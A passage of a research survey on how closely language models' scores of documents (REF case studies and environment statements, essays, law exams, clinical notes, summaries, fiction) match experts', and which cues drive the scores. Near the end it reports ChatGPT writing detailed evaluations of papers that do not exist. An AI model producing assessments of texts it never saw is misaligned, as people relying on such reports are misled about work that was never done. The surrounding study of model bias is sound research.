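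The departmental proxy offers an explanation, because departments that do strong research also tend to get good impact scores. Kousha and Thelwall cite a study of the 2014 REF by Wooldridge and King (2019), in which a statistical model that relied mostly on the citation rates of the underlying research correlated at 0.532 with departments' impact scores in the physical sciences and engineering. A language model could therefore do better than chance by giving higher scores when the reference list includes prestigious journals. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this. Four models scored candidates with varied backgrounds, and publishing in a prestigious journal raised the scores 5.7 times as much as coming from a prestigious institution.

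A two-stage procedure modelled on the human reviewers' instructions did no better than scoring the impact alone. Under the REF's rules, a case study gets no stars if the research behind it was not excellent, so assessors have to consider the research too. But they very rarely gave a case study no stars, so a separate check on the research could add little.

### Why whole departments give higher correlations

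When Thelwall, Kousha and He averaged Gemma's scores for all the case studies from each department, the correlation with experts' scores rose from 0.37 to 0.55. Kousha and Thelwall had found the same effect with GPT-4o mini, with the correlation reaching 0.71 for departments in sport and exercise sciences. Averaging raised the correlation without making the model any better at judging individual case studies.

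Let m be the model's score for one case study, M the model's average for the department and d the department's REF average. All the case studies from one department share the same d, so d has the same covariance with m as with M (if larger departments count for proportionally more). Only the spread of the model's scores changes, and

corr(M, d) = corr(m, d) × sd(m) / sd(M),

where sd is the standard deviation. Averages vary less than single scores, so the last fraction is greater than 1. Suppose every department submits four case studies, and the model's scores for any two from the same department correlate at 0.2. Then sd(M)/sd(m) is √((1 + 3 × 0.2)/4), or 0.63, and a correlation of 0.35 for single case studies becomes 0.35/0.63, or 0.55, for departments.

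Averaging the scores of a department's case studies evens out real differences between them as well as random error, but it doesn't remove the effect of anything they share, such as the university's name. A bias towards famous universities would therefore account for more of the variation in departmental averages than in individual scores.

Neither figure shows whether the model can tell a department's best case study from its worst, because both case studies have the same reference score. Kousha and Thelwall suggest that universities could use the scores as a second opinion when reviewing their own drafts, but their data can't test how well the model compares drafts from the same department.

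### Research environment statements

Each department that enters the REF writes one environment statement and gets its own published profile of environment scores. The reference score is therefore for the statement itself, which makes this a more direct test than the one for case studies.

Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd had GPT-4o mini score 1,872 research environment statements five times each, using a "very strict" prompt that allowed half points. Unlike the model, the assessors also had tables of research income and doctoral degrees and a statement from the university as a whole. The rank correlation between the model's scores and the assessors' was above 0.7 in 14 of the 34 fields and between 0.6 and 0.7 in 13 more. It was highest in sociology, at 0.794. Theology reached 0.761, so the model did not do badly in all of the humanities. As usual, its scores were too generous, averaging above 3.65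 in every field.

Kousha and colleagues also tried two newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the 58 statements in communication, media and library studies. GPT-5 had a rank correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.69 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.67 for GPT-4o mini. The 95% confidence intervals for GPT-5 (roughly 0.71 to 0.89) and GPT-4o mini (roughly 0.50 to 0.79) overlap, so GPT-5's lead is promising but uncertain.

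GPT-5 mentioned funding as a weakness in all 29 of its reports on statements that averaged 3.5 or less, often quoting the department's income. Human assessors may give funding similar weight. Kousha and colleagues cite an analysis of the 2014 REF by Pinar and Unlu (2020), in which research income per member of staff predicted higher environment scores in 31 of 36 fields. Inglis, Gadd and Stokoe (2024) found that the topics departments wrote about in their 2021 statements accounted for about 59% of the variation in the panels' scores, equivalent to a correlation of 0.77. Their analysis was fitted to the scores, whereas ChatGPT had no examples to learn from.

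The model failed in classics, where there were only 17 statements, and in clinical medicine, where rho was 0.30 and not statistically significant. GPT-4o mini gave 4* to 23 of the 31 clinical medicine departments, while the REF panel gave it to four. Clinical medicine had the highest research income of any field, at £9.9 billion, so most of its departments look impressive by general standards. The panel could compare them with one another, but the model scored each separately. GPT-5.1's rho was similar, at 0.31. With so few departments, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.6.

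### Could the model be recognising the university?

A model could easily identify the university that wrote an environment statement, and its score might then reflect the university's reputation instead of the text. The result might even be in the model's training data, because the REF publishes the scores and universities advertise good ones. King's College London, for example, states on its website that its clinical medicine submission received 4* for 100% of its research environment.

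As with journal articles, though, memorised results are an unlikely explanation. Kousha and colleagues doubt that a model could link many statements to their scores, and the failure in clinical medicine supports that doubt.

General reputation is harder to rule out. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of simulated peer review, found that language models penalised work from less prestigious institutions. But it also points out that an affiliation can carry real information about resources and track record. This applies particularly to environment statements, because a department's resources are part of what assessors judge.

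Reputation may also influence the assessors. Pinar and Unlu found that members of the Russell Group, an association of leading research universities, tended to get higher environment scores even after allowing for income and size. If the model and the assessors favour the same universities, their scores will correlate better for a reason unrelated to the statements. Researchers could measure this by swapping the universities' names and scoring the statements again, although the income figures would still identify some of the universities.

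### Which differences come from the documents?

| Document | Reference score | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Citation counts | GPT-4o mini | 0.36 to 0.38 |
| Single case studies | Departmental average | GPT-4o mini | 0.36 |
| Single case studies | Departmental average | Gemma 3 27B | 0.37 |
| Case studies averaged by department | Departmental average | Gemma 3 27B | 0.55 |
| Environment statements | The statement's own score | GPT-4o mini | 0.60 to 0.79 in 27 of 34 fields |

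The correlations for books and single case studies are nearly the same, but this is a coincidence, because the books were compared with citations and the case studies with a proxy for expert scores.

About half of the gap between case studies and environment statements comes from the reference score. Each department has only one environment statement, so the fair comparison is with case studies averaged by department, for which the figure is 0.55. The rest may come from the documents, because an environment statement contains concrete facts about income, staff and students that a model can use, while the value of an impact is more a matter of opinion. Reputation could also explain some of it, as could the assessors' consistency, although nobody knows how closely two assessors would agree on either kind of document.

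The reference score also makes it harder to compare case studies with journal articles. GPT-4o mini's average correlation within a field was 0.252 for articles, near the bottom of its range for case studies. But departments submitted an average of about 100 outputs and fewer than four case studies, so each case study makes up a large part of its own reference score. Even if all departments were equally good on average, a case study's true score would correlate with the mean of k case studies at 1/√k, or about 0.53 for the average department. In clinical medicine, the equivalent maximum for articles was only 0.226.

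Kousha and Thelwall could not calculate the actual ceiling for case studies, because assessors scored several aspects of each one and the REF published only the combined results. If the ceiling is between 0.53 and 1, and GPT-4o mini responds only to quality, its scores would have a correlation of between 0.36 and 0.67 with the experts' scores for individual case studies. That range is too wide to show whether the model judges impact better than it judges research.

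## How well do they match experts on essays, clinical notes, summaries and fiction?

Researchers have also compared language models' scores with those of teachers, physicians and editors. Agreement varies even more than in research assessment, from about zero for some university essays to above 0.9 for some law exams. People have scored most of these texts directly, so researchers rarely need proxies. But the scorers range from law professors to members of the public answering a survey, and a model that matches one group may not match another.

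### Student essays

Computers have marked essays since 1966, when Project Essay Grade predicted teachers' scores from features such as word count and punctuation. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies of language models scoring essays. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 in the 38 studies for which the review recorded it. In 22 others, correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.91, with many between 0.5 and 0.8. The Educational Testing Service said in a 2012 report that weighted kappa for automated scoring should preferably be at least 0.70, and many of the studies fall short of that.

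Li and colleagues did not calculate an average, because some studies gave only their best result and others gave dozens. They noticed that agreement tended to be higher when the model had a detailed rubric and example essays, and when the essays came from standard public collections instead of a classroom. Results on the public collections may overstate agreement, because one of the most popular has been online with its scores since 2012 and a model could have been trained on it.

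At the low end, *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) found weighted kappas between −0.04 and 0.02 for every model tested on university essays. The models also agreed only weakly with one another, so they probably didn't rank the essays well either.

The most informative recent test is by Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*. They collected 761 psychology assignments that staff at three English universities had marked as part of students' degrees, and had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the same work. They used a fifth of the assignments to choose a prompt for each model and tested it on the rest. Of the three models, GPT-5.4 had the highest rank correlation with the staff's marks at Cambridge, 0.67, but the lowest at Manchester Metropolitan, 0.34.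 Claude had the highest at Manchester Metropolitan, 0.43, and at Nottingham, 0.46.

Each assignment had only one official mark, so Corsi and colleagues could not measure how well the markers agreed. An older study of psychology degrees in the UK found correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between first and second markers on compulsory units. The Cambridge result falls within that range, and the other results are at or below its lower end.

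Manchester Metropolitan was the hardest case even though its marks were the most spread out of the three, so range restriction doesn't explain the result. Corsi and colleagues calculated that the different mix of grades accounted for only 12% of the gap in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge. The rest could come from the assignments, the students' writing or less consistent marking, but their data can't separate these causes.

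All three models avoided extreme marks. Their combined mark was on average 11.6 points above the staff mark for work that staff had marked below 50, and 11.9 points below it for first-class work (70 and above). Some of this gap would appear even with a perfect marker, because an assignment with a very high mark was probably marked generously. If the average is 63 and the reliability of the marks is 0.7, work marked at 75 deserves 63 + 0.7 × 12, or 71.4, on average. A perfect marker would seem to undermark it by 3.6 points, much less than 11.9.

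Averaging the three models was no better than using the best one, because they tended to make the same mistakes. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with an expected 19% if their errors were independent.

### Law exams, with and without a rubric

Some of the highest agreement figures for any kind of document come from law school exams. *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on final exams in four subjects at leading US law schools. According to *GradeLegal* (2026), a later study of German exams, the test used GPT-5 and 205 students' scripts. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of this field, gives the correlations with the professors' grades (Pearson's r) as 0.66 to 0.80 with a bare prompt and 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's own rubric. Neither scoring each element of the rubric separately nor comparing scripts in pairs helped.

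The same professor wrote the rubric and gave the grades, so a correlation of 0.93 means the model applied that professor's standards faithfully. Eric Posner, who co-wrote the paper, makes this point in the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* He adds that a detailed rubric leaves less room to reward an unexpected answer. Another professor might have graded quite differently. In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide, and the reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58.

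An early negative result on grading German law exams soon went out of date. One group had Llama 3 and Mixtral, two open-weight models, grade criminal-law scripts, found correlations with human grades no higher than about 0.06, and concluded that the task was too complex for language models. The models had neither a sample solution nor a rubric. *GradeLegal* reused those scripts with newer models, and Nagl reports a weighted kappa of 0.31 without either aid and 0.60 with both. On a set of only 16 public-law scripts, the same aids raised kappa from 0.58 to 0.91, which equals the agreement between the instructor and the teaching assistants. Better models and better instructions both seem to have contributed to the improvement. But the aids that helped GPT-5 made its successor, GPT-5.1, agree less with the human graders.

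A sample solution and general criteria can be enough for a model to score about as well as a human reviewer. In BenGER, another German project that Nagl reviews, the scores of a model given a sample solution and ten general criteria correlated at 0.76 with the average of three reviewers' scores. The reliability of one reviewer was 0.63, which implies that a fourth reviewer's scores would have correlated with that average at about 0.73.

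A model can miss fundamental errors even when it has full instructions. In a Polish study, a model had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis for an exam that qualifies people to hear public procurement appeals. It gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examining committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

### Application statements

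Universities have also started to use models to assess applicants' personal statements, which, like grant proposals, describe what someone hopes to do. *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) describes how Purdue University did this for a summer research programme. Eligibility rules cut about 3,000 applications to 1,200, and GPT-5.2 then scored each statement from 0 to 3 on six qualities, such as initiative. The scoring took one night and cost $25. A coordinator spent about four hours checking the results and drawing up a shortlist, which had previously taken a team several weeks.

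Purdue did not formally compare the model's scores with human scores, so the model's accuracy is unknown. The coordinator's scores for about nine example statements can't be used to test it, because the staff adjusted the prompt until the model reproduced them.

They did compare three OpenAI models with one another. For statements that GPT-5.2 scored at 13 or more out of 18, the highest and lowest of the three scores differed by about two points or less on average. For statements that it scored below 10, the average gap was at least four points. GPT-4o tended to give weak statements higher scores than the other models did, which would widen the gap without necessarily changing how the statements rank. Still, a programme that used one model's scores to discard the weakest applications would be relying on scores in the range where the three models differ most.

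An earlier version of Purdue's rubric included qualities such as "contagious enthusiasm". The model scored more consistently once each level described something a reader could find in the text, such as having applied for competitive opportunities.

### Clinical notes and advice

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies that report a correlation between a model's scores and those of health experts. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. Those for open-ended counselling tended to be at the lower end, and those for clinical summaries were among the highest.

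In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), licensed physicians and a model used the same rubrics to score 150 clinical notes based on 50 patient cases. Their scores had correlations of 0.66 to 0.86, depending on the rubric. Three language models had written the notes, which may have been easier to rank if one of those models was clearly better than another. The result also doesn't show how well a model would score notes written by physicians.

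Physicians' agreement is easy to overstate. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents a nine-part scale for summaries of patients' records and gives two measures of agreement among its evaluators. The intraclass correlation is 0.867, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, is 0.575. The two figures are compatible if the first describes the average of the study's five evaluators, because the Spearman–Brown formula then gives 0.57 for a single evaluator. A model that correlated at 0.7 with one evaluator on this scale would be close to the ceiling of about 0.75.

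Results for advice to patients are mixed. *CQA-Eval* (2025) cites one study in which experts agreed with GPT-4o about the correctness of clinical answers 75% of the time, and another that found much lower agreement in dietetics and mental health. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinically trained experts rated 60 replies to people in distress on three qualities, including how well they soothed the person. Claude's and Qwen's ratings agreed with the experts' average with kappas of 0.63 to 0.72. The experts' agreement with each other ranged from 0.40 to 0.80.

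### Summaries and translations

Researchers have compared automatic scores of translations and summaries with human ratings for more than twenty years. Older programs, such as BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries, count the words and phrases a text shares with a reference text written by a person. They can give a low score to a good text that uses different words. Nagl cites a study of legal summaries in which ROUGE correlated with experts' scores at only 0.13 to 0.21.

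Language models usually do better on summaries. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 sets of human judgements. On NewsRoom, a set of news summaries, GPT-4o's average rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.59, compared with 0.62 between one human rater and the average of all the raters. On SummEval, another set of summaries, GPT-4o reached only 0.35, while the open-weight model Mixtral 8x22B reached 0.54.

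WMT is a long-running machine translation competition. On translations from its 2020 round, GPT-4o's agreement with experts was 0.63 for English to German and 0.54 for Chinese to English. On those from the 2023 round, it fell to 0.22 and 0.17. This may be because translation programs had improved, leaving fewer bad translations to spot.

In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, more recent models agreed with people almost as closely as people agreed with each other. Three models and three people rated the same 300 answers. A model's ratings correlated with a person's at about 0.65 on average, compared with 0.71 between two people and 0.83 between two models.

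Models still have difficulty scoring specialist summaries. Swiss courts publish headnotes, which state the main legal points of a decision. In a study that Nagl reviews, a model's scores for AI-written headnotes had a rank correlation of 0.26 with experts' ratings, no higher than that of a version of ROUGE.

### Fiction

The first results for fiction were very poor. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 judged short stories on tests of creativity. The correlations between their judgements and those of experts were close to zero. The experts agreed moderately with one another (kappa = 0.41), so noise in their judgements can't explain correlations that low.

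The next generation of models did little better. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) combined five collections of paired texts, with 4,729 judgements, mostly by experts, of which text was better written. GPT-4o and two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, chose the better text about half the time, as random guessing would. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), 14 models averaged 53.9% accuracy on pairs of creative texts, and models that were better at reasoning had no advantage. If the pairs were random, that accuracy would correspond to a correlation of about 0.12.

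Training on experts' decisions helped considerably. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 pairs of paragraphs, each an AI draft and a professional writer's edit of it, and the best model then picked the better text 74% of the time. This suggests that experts' preferences are consistent enough for a model to learn. But a professional had written or edited the better text in many of the test pairs, so the model may have succeeded partly by recognising AI prose and marking it down. Models without this training often prefer machine-written text, as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 still did in 2026 when they judged sections of academic papers in *Aligning Autoresearch*.

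*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) compared a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, with three annotators who rated 200 retold stories on qualities such as whether the plot was complete. The model's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.44 with the median of the annotators' ratings, while each annotator's correlation with the median of the other two averaged 0.40. The comparison slightly favours the model, since a median of three ratings is less noisy than a median of two. The criteria concern a story's structure, so the result doesn't show whether newer models share professional writers' taste.

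Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) reached a more negative conclusion in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*. Members of the public and one open-weight model rated 100 stories by people and 100 by AI on 11 qualities. For the human stories, Kendall's tau between the public's ratings and the model's was 0.31 for how elaborate a story was, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Tutone and colleagues call this a severe misalignment, which is plainly true for surprise, but the tau for creativity corresponds to a rho of about 0.34, not far below Gemini's result. The model's creativity scores were also bunched at the top of the scale, with 5 out of 5 for every AI story and an average of 4.90 for the human stories.

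Results for other literary texts are better. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, 2025) ranked 90 poems by where they had appeared, as a proxy for quality. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o matched this ranking better than non-expert human judges did. In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed well with two human raters, who also agreed closely with each other. GPT-4o agreed with them less.

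### Do models judge like lay readers?

Experts and lay readers can want different things from a text. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) asked both groups to choose between passages by human authors and AI imitations. When the AI had worked from examples in its prompt, experts preferred the human writing 82.7% of the time and lay readers 44.0%. The lay readers often praised text that flowed well or was easy to follow. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) similarly identified a group, mostly lay readers, who valued readability and a rich vocabulary.

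Models may share these preferences. In JUDGE-BENCH, every model's scores correlated better with non-experts' ratings than with experts'. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts and models both rely on surface features, though they call this speculative. Experts and non-experts mostly rated different kinds of text, so the experts' tasks may simply have been harder. In one case, experts and crowd workers judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, and GPT-4o agreed about equally badly with both (kappas of −0.20 and −0.22).

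In the study of replies to people in distress, by contrast, both models agreed with the experts more closely than lay readers did. The lay readers' average ratings reached kappas of only 0.41 to 0.53 with the experts' average. A model's ratings can therefore be closer to experts' than the public's are, at least when the experts have clearly defined what they are looking for.

On specialist tasks, models' scores can match experts' little better than chance. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) tested 12 models on replies to hateful posts. Even the model that agreed best with the experts overall, OLMo 2 32B, had an average kappa of 0.06 with them when it scored replies one at a time. When it compared replies written for different posts, its average kappa was 0.05 with the experts and 0.21 with the other models.

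### Is the variation real?

The table gives the main results. A dash marks a row without a comparable human figure.

| Document | Reference score | Model and year | Measure | Result | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology assignments, Cambridge | Official mark | GPT-5.4, 2026 | rho | 0.67 | 0.47 to 0.93 in an older study |
| Psychology assignments, Manchester Metropolitan | Official mark | GPT-5.4, 2026 | rho | 0.34 | 0.47 to 0.93 in an older study |
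| US law exams, bare prompt | Professor's grade | GPT-5, 2025 | r | 0.66 to 0.80 | 0.58 in a 1968 study |
| US law exams, with rubric | Professor's grade | GPT-5, 2025 | r | 0.78 to 0.93 | — |
| Clinical notes | Physicians' scores | Model judge, 2026 | r | 0.66 to 0.86 | — |
| Replies to people in distress | Average of two experts | Claude and Qwen, 2026 | kappa | 0.63 to 0.72 | 0.40 to 0.80 |
| News summaries | Average human rating | GPT-4o, 2024 | rho | 0.59 | 0.62 |
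| Grammar and translation answers | One person's rating | Three models, 2026 | r | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Retold stories | Median of three annotators | Gemini 3 Flash, 2026 | rho | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Short stories, creativity | Survey readers' ratings | Open-weight model, 2026 | tau | 0.23 | — |
| Replies to hateful posts | Experts' scores | OLMo 2 32B, 2026 | kappa | 0.06 | — |

These studies used different models, prompts and statistics, which could explain some of the variation in their results. JUDGE-BENCH removes most of those differences. Bavaresco and colleagues gave every model the human raters' original instructions where these had survived, and used rank correlations for all the graded scores. GPT-4o's correlations still ranged from 0.17, for the Chinese translations of 2023, to 0.82, for solutions to school mathematics problems. Newer models would presumably do better overall, but a spread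 this wide from a single model must come largely from the texts, the qualities being judged and the human ratings.

The consistency of the human raters seems to explain part of it. For eight of the sets with graded scores, JUDGE-BENCH reports how well one rater's scores match the average of all the raters. Across those eight, this figure correlates with GPT-4o's result at about 0.6 (Pearson's r), so the model tended to do better where people agreed more. Eight sets are too few to be confident, and there are clear exceptions. On two sets of chatbot conversations, the human figures were 0.61 and 0.56, but GPT-4o's were only 0.22 and 0.26. All the models did badly at judging whether a conversation was engaging, perhaps because that depends more on a reader's reaction than on anything visible in the text.

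A wide range of quality should also help. A mathematics solution may contain an outright mistake, which is much easier to detect than a small difference in style. But a wide range isn't enough on its own. In the psychology assignments, the university with the widest spread of marks had the lowest correlations.

Some of the highest agreement figures come from models given rubrics, but what the rubric contains matters. The law professors' rubrics set out what a good answer to a particular question should contain, so the model could check for it. Corsi and colleagues gave their models each university's general marking criteria, which have to cover every assignment. The full criteria improved none of the three models' marking and increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks.

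Even a task-specific rubric can fail, whether experts or models use it. In JudgmentBench, another study that Nagl reviews, practising lawyers assessed AI-written answers to legal tasks, which the researchers had produced at three levels of quality. The lawyers' rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order when they compared answers in pairs, but only 0.15 when they used a rubric written for each task. GPT-5.4 showed a smaller gap, with 0.38 from pairs and 0.20 from the rubric. The rubrics apparently left out much of what made the better answers better, so a model that follows them exactly will miss it too.

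## What are the models responding to?

For published articles, models' scores match experts' about as well from abstracts as from full texts. An abstract can include a study's findings and why its authors think they matter, but a reader can't tell from it whether the study was done properly. Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the scores are guesses rather than evaluations. They suggest several reasons why the full text adds so little: models can struggle to find the relevant parts of a long document, they may misread passages such as an author's criticism of earlier work, and peer reviewers have already checked the claims in a published abstract.

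If journals have filtered out most unsound work, the remaining articles differ mainly in originality and importance, and an abstract reveals more about those than about rigour. An expert who read only abstracts might also guess the scores fairly well. So the models' success with abstracts alone doesn't by itself show that their scores are unrelated to quality. The scores could be based on an article's topic and methods, its writing, its authors' claims, the model's memory of it, or a check of its argument.

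### Topic, method and age

Some topics and methods reliably raise or lower a model's scores. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which ChatGPT tended to give tourism articles higher scores for complex statistics and lower scores for surveys. In library and information science, models gave higher scores to articles with technical terms, theory, experiments and algorithms, and lower scores to those about libraries or students. If experts share these preferences, a model can agree with them without judging the quality of the research, but otherwise its scores will differ from theirs, as with the patient trials in clinical medicine.

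*Research evaluation with ChatGPT* (Thelwall and Kurt, 2024) measured how much several other factors matter. GPT-4o mini scored 117,650 articles from 26 fields once each, using their titles and abstracts. The articles came from 2003, 2008, 2013, 2018 and 2023. To keep their quality as steady as possible, the study used only journals that published in all five years.

| Factor | Average share of the variation in scores within a field | Range across fields |
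|---|---|---|
| Publication year | 3.6% | 0.6% to 9.4% |
| Abstract length | 3.3% | 0.0% to 11.7% |
| Year, length and first author's country together | 12% | 5% to 21% |

Newer articles had higher average scores in every field, although the prompt did not include their dates. Human assessors can take into account what was new when an article was published, but the model apparently does not. The effect is small within a field, and comparing articles only with others from the same year removes it.

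The effect of abstract length may reflect real differences in quality rather than a bias. In the five fields where the effect was strongest, Thelwall and Kurt found that it came more from differences between journals than from differences within them, where length's correlation with the score was only 0.11 to 0.25. Some of the journals with short abstracts published case reports or summaries for local readers, which deserve low scores under the REF's criteria.

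Articles whose first author came from one of the ten countries that publish the most also tended to score higher, with India the main exception. English-speaking countries had no clear advantage. These data can't separate a bias against poorer countries from the effects of lower research funding.

Together these factors leave 88% of the variation unexplained. Some of that is randomness in a single run, so the factors would probably explain more of the variation in scores averaged over several runs.

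### Writing style

Kousha and Thelwall compared the readability of 99,277 REF abstracts with the average of three OpenAI models' scores. Thelwall also individually scored a sample of 500 articles in each health and life science field. In clinical medicine, the number of words per sentence correlated at 0.306 with the models' scores and 0.150 with Thelwall's. The correlation with the models' scores was also higher in the other five fields.

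The gap looks wider among all 9,602 clinical medicine articles, at 0.266 against 0.039, but the reference score there is a departmental average. Dividing 0.039 by the field's ceiling of 0.226 gives about 0.17, close to the figure for Thelwall's own scores.

Sentence length could explain only a little of the agreement between models and experts. If it were the only thing the two sets of scores had in common, they would correlate at the product of its correlations with each, 0.306 × 0.150, or about 0.05. The best model's scores in Thelwall and Mohammadi's tests correlated with Thelwall's at 0.427. Nine or ten unrelated cues, each as strong as sentence length, would together produce a correlation that high, so a model could reach a moderate correlation from many weak signs of quality.

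A correlation can't show that long sentences cause higher scores, since more technical research may need longer sentences. Controlled experiments avoid this problem by changing the writing and keeping the research the same. The largest, *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), used Claude Opus 5 to rewrite 504 submissions to ICLR 2026. Each paper had one version typical of native English writing, one typical of non-native writing (both grammatical), one confident version and one cautious version. Claude was instructed to keep the claims and evidence the same, and several automatic measures of similarity suggested that it largely did.

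Six models reviewed the rewritten papers one at a time and rated them out of 10. None had a statistically significant preference between native and non-native writing. All six preferred confident writing:

| Model | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
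| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

A paper counts as accepted here if its rating is above 4.5. Gemma and Qwen rated nearly every paper far above that, so a change of style rarely affected whether a paper was accepted.

The effect is mostly a penalty for caution. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models scored the cautious versions significantly below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions significantly above them. Most authors would therefore gain little by sounding surer. Some penalty may be reasonable, because a paper that hedges nine times as often as the original gives the impression that its authors doubt their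 results. Macharla Vasu and colleagues did not have human reviewers score the rewritten papers, so it is unclear whether people's scores would have changed less.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference for confident writing when measured as a ratio, but it also agreed most with human reviewers on the original papers. A model can therefore match experts well and still be easily swayed by style.

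Smaller changes may also affect scores. In *Review Arcade* (2026), superficial automated rewriting raised the overall score of 36% of papers. Because models' scores vary from run to run, some of those scores would probably have risen without any rewriting.

### The authors' own claims

In his first study, Thelwall suggested that ChatGPT might be picking out what authors say about the significance, rigour and originality of their own work. This would explain why abstracts are enough, since authors make these claims there, and why the scores are usually too high.

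Other studies offer some support. According to *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (2025), when models summarize papers and list their strengths, they stay close to the papers' wording, whereas human reviewers more often bring in outside context. In a small experiment in *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025), adding exaggerated claims without any data to an article raised its score. When asked whether another paper addressed an important question, the model relied mainly on the abstract, even when it had more of the text.

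But models don't simply reward words of praise, as Thelwall and Cox found with the blurbs of social science books.

Relying on authors' claims could work moderately well for published articles. A strong paper gives its authors more to claim, and reviewers and editors often make authors tone down unsupported claims. It should work less well where nobody has checked the claims.

### Do the models remember the articles?

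A model might have read an article during training, or read what other people wrote about it. To find out how much models remember, Thelwall, in *Do Large Language Models Know Basic Facts about Journal Articles?* (2026), gave GPT-4o mini the titles and abstracts of 64,055 articles from 2021. It had to guess each article's journal, year, first author's affiliation and citation count without searching the web. Six other models did the same for about 1,000 of the year's most cited articles and about 1,000 uncited ones. These are the shares of correct guesses for the two OpenAI models, counting an affiliation as correct if it belonged to any of the authors:

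| Model and articles | Journal | Affiliation | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, most cited | 32.6% | 13.6% | 48.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, uncited | 2.7% | 6.7% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4.1, most cited | 56.8% | 18.5% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4.1, uncited | 6.4% | 8.0% | 21.5% |

GPT-4o mini's guesses at citation counts had a rank correlation of 0.21 with the real counts for the most cited articles. These articles had a median of 784 citations, so they are far better known than most. For articles from eight large journals, the correlation was close to zero within each journal. GPT-4o mini also usually named the wrong journal for these articles, and its most common guess at the affiliation was often "University of XYZ".

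GPT-4o mini could so rarely identify an article's university that it is very unlikely to have recalled REF results. Recall is harder to rule out for newer models, because GPT-4.1 could name the journal for most of the highly cited articles and Claude Opus 5.5 recognised many of Guo's conference papers from their titles.

A model could also absorb a paper's reputation without being able to name its journal. Retracted articles can test this, because a model that had absorbed their reputations should give them low scores. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) examined 217 articles that had attracted a lot of media attention and had been retracted or corrected, or had raised other concerns. GPT-4o mini scored each one 30 times from its title and abstract. None of its 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant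 error, and 73% of the articles had average scores between 3* and 4*.

The original set also mistakenly included two articles with retraction notices in place of their abstracts. Their average scores were 1.01* and 1.13*. The model thus gave very low scores when the text it was given included a retraction notice, but there was little sign that it used knowledge of retractions from its training. The 27 articles with averages below 2.5* may be an exception, although the model's reports gave other reasons for those scores.

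Asking models directly produced a similar result. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open-weight models about 161 well-known retracted articles. Each model failed to identify 82% to 88% of the articles as retracted.

These results are stronger evidence that the models didn't draw on knowledge of the retractions than that they judged the articles badly. Fraud may not be visible in an abstract, and journals retract some articles for reasons that don't make the findings wrong, such as duplicate publication. A human reader with only the abstract might also give many of these articles a high score.

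### Do the models check the argument?

A model can write a convincing assessment even when it has no text to assess. *Using Large Language Models for Research Evaluation in the REF* (2025), the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of a talk by Thelwall, says that ChatGPT will write detailed evaluations of papers that don't exist. A model may still use the text when it has one.

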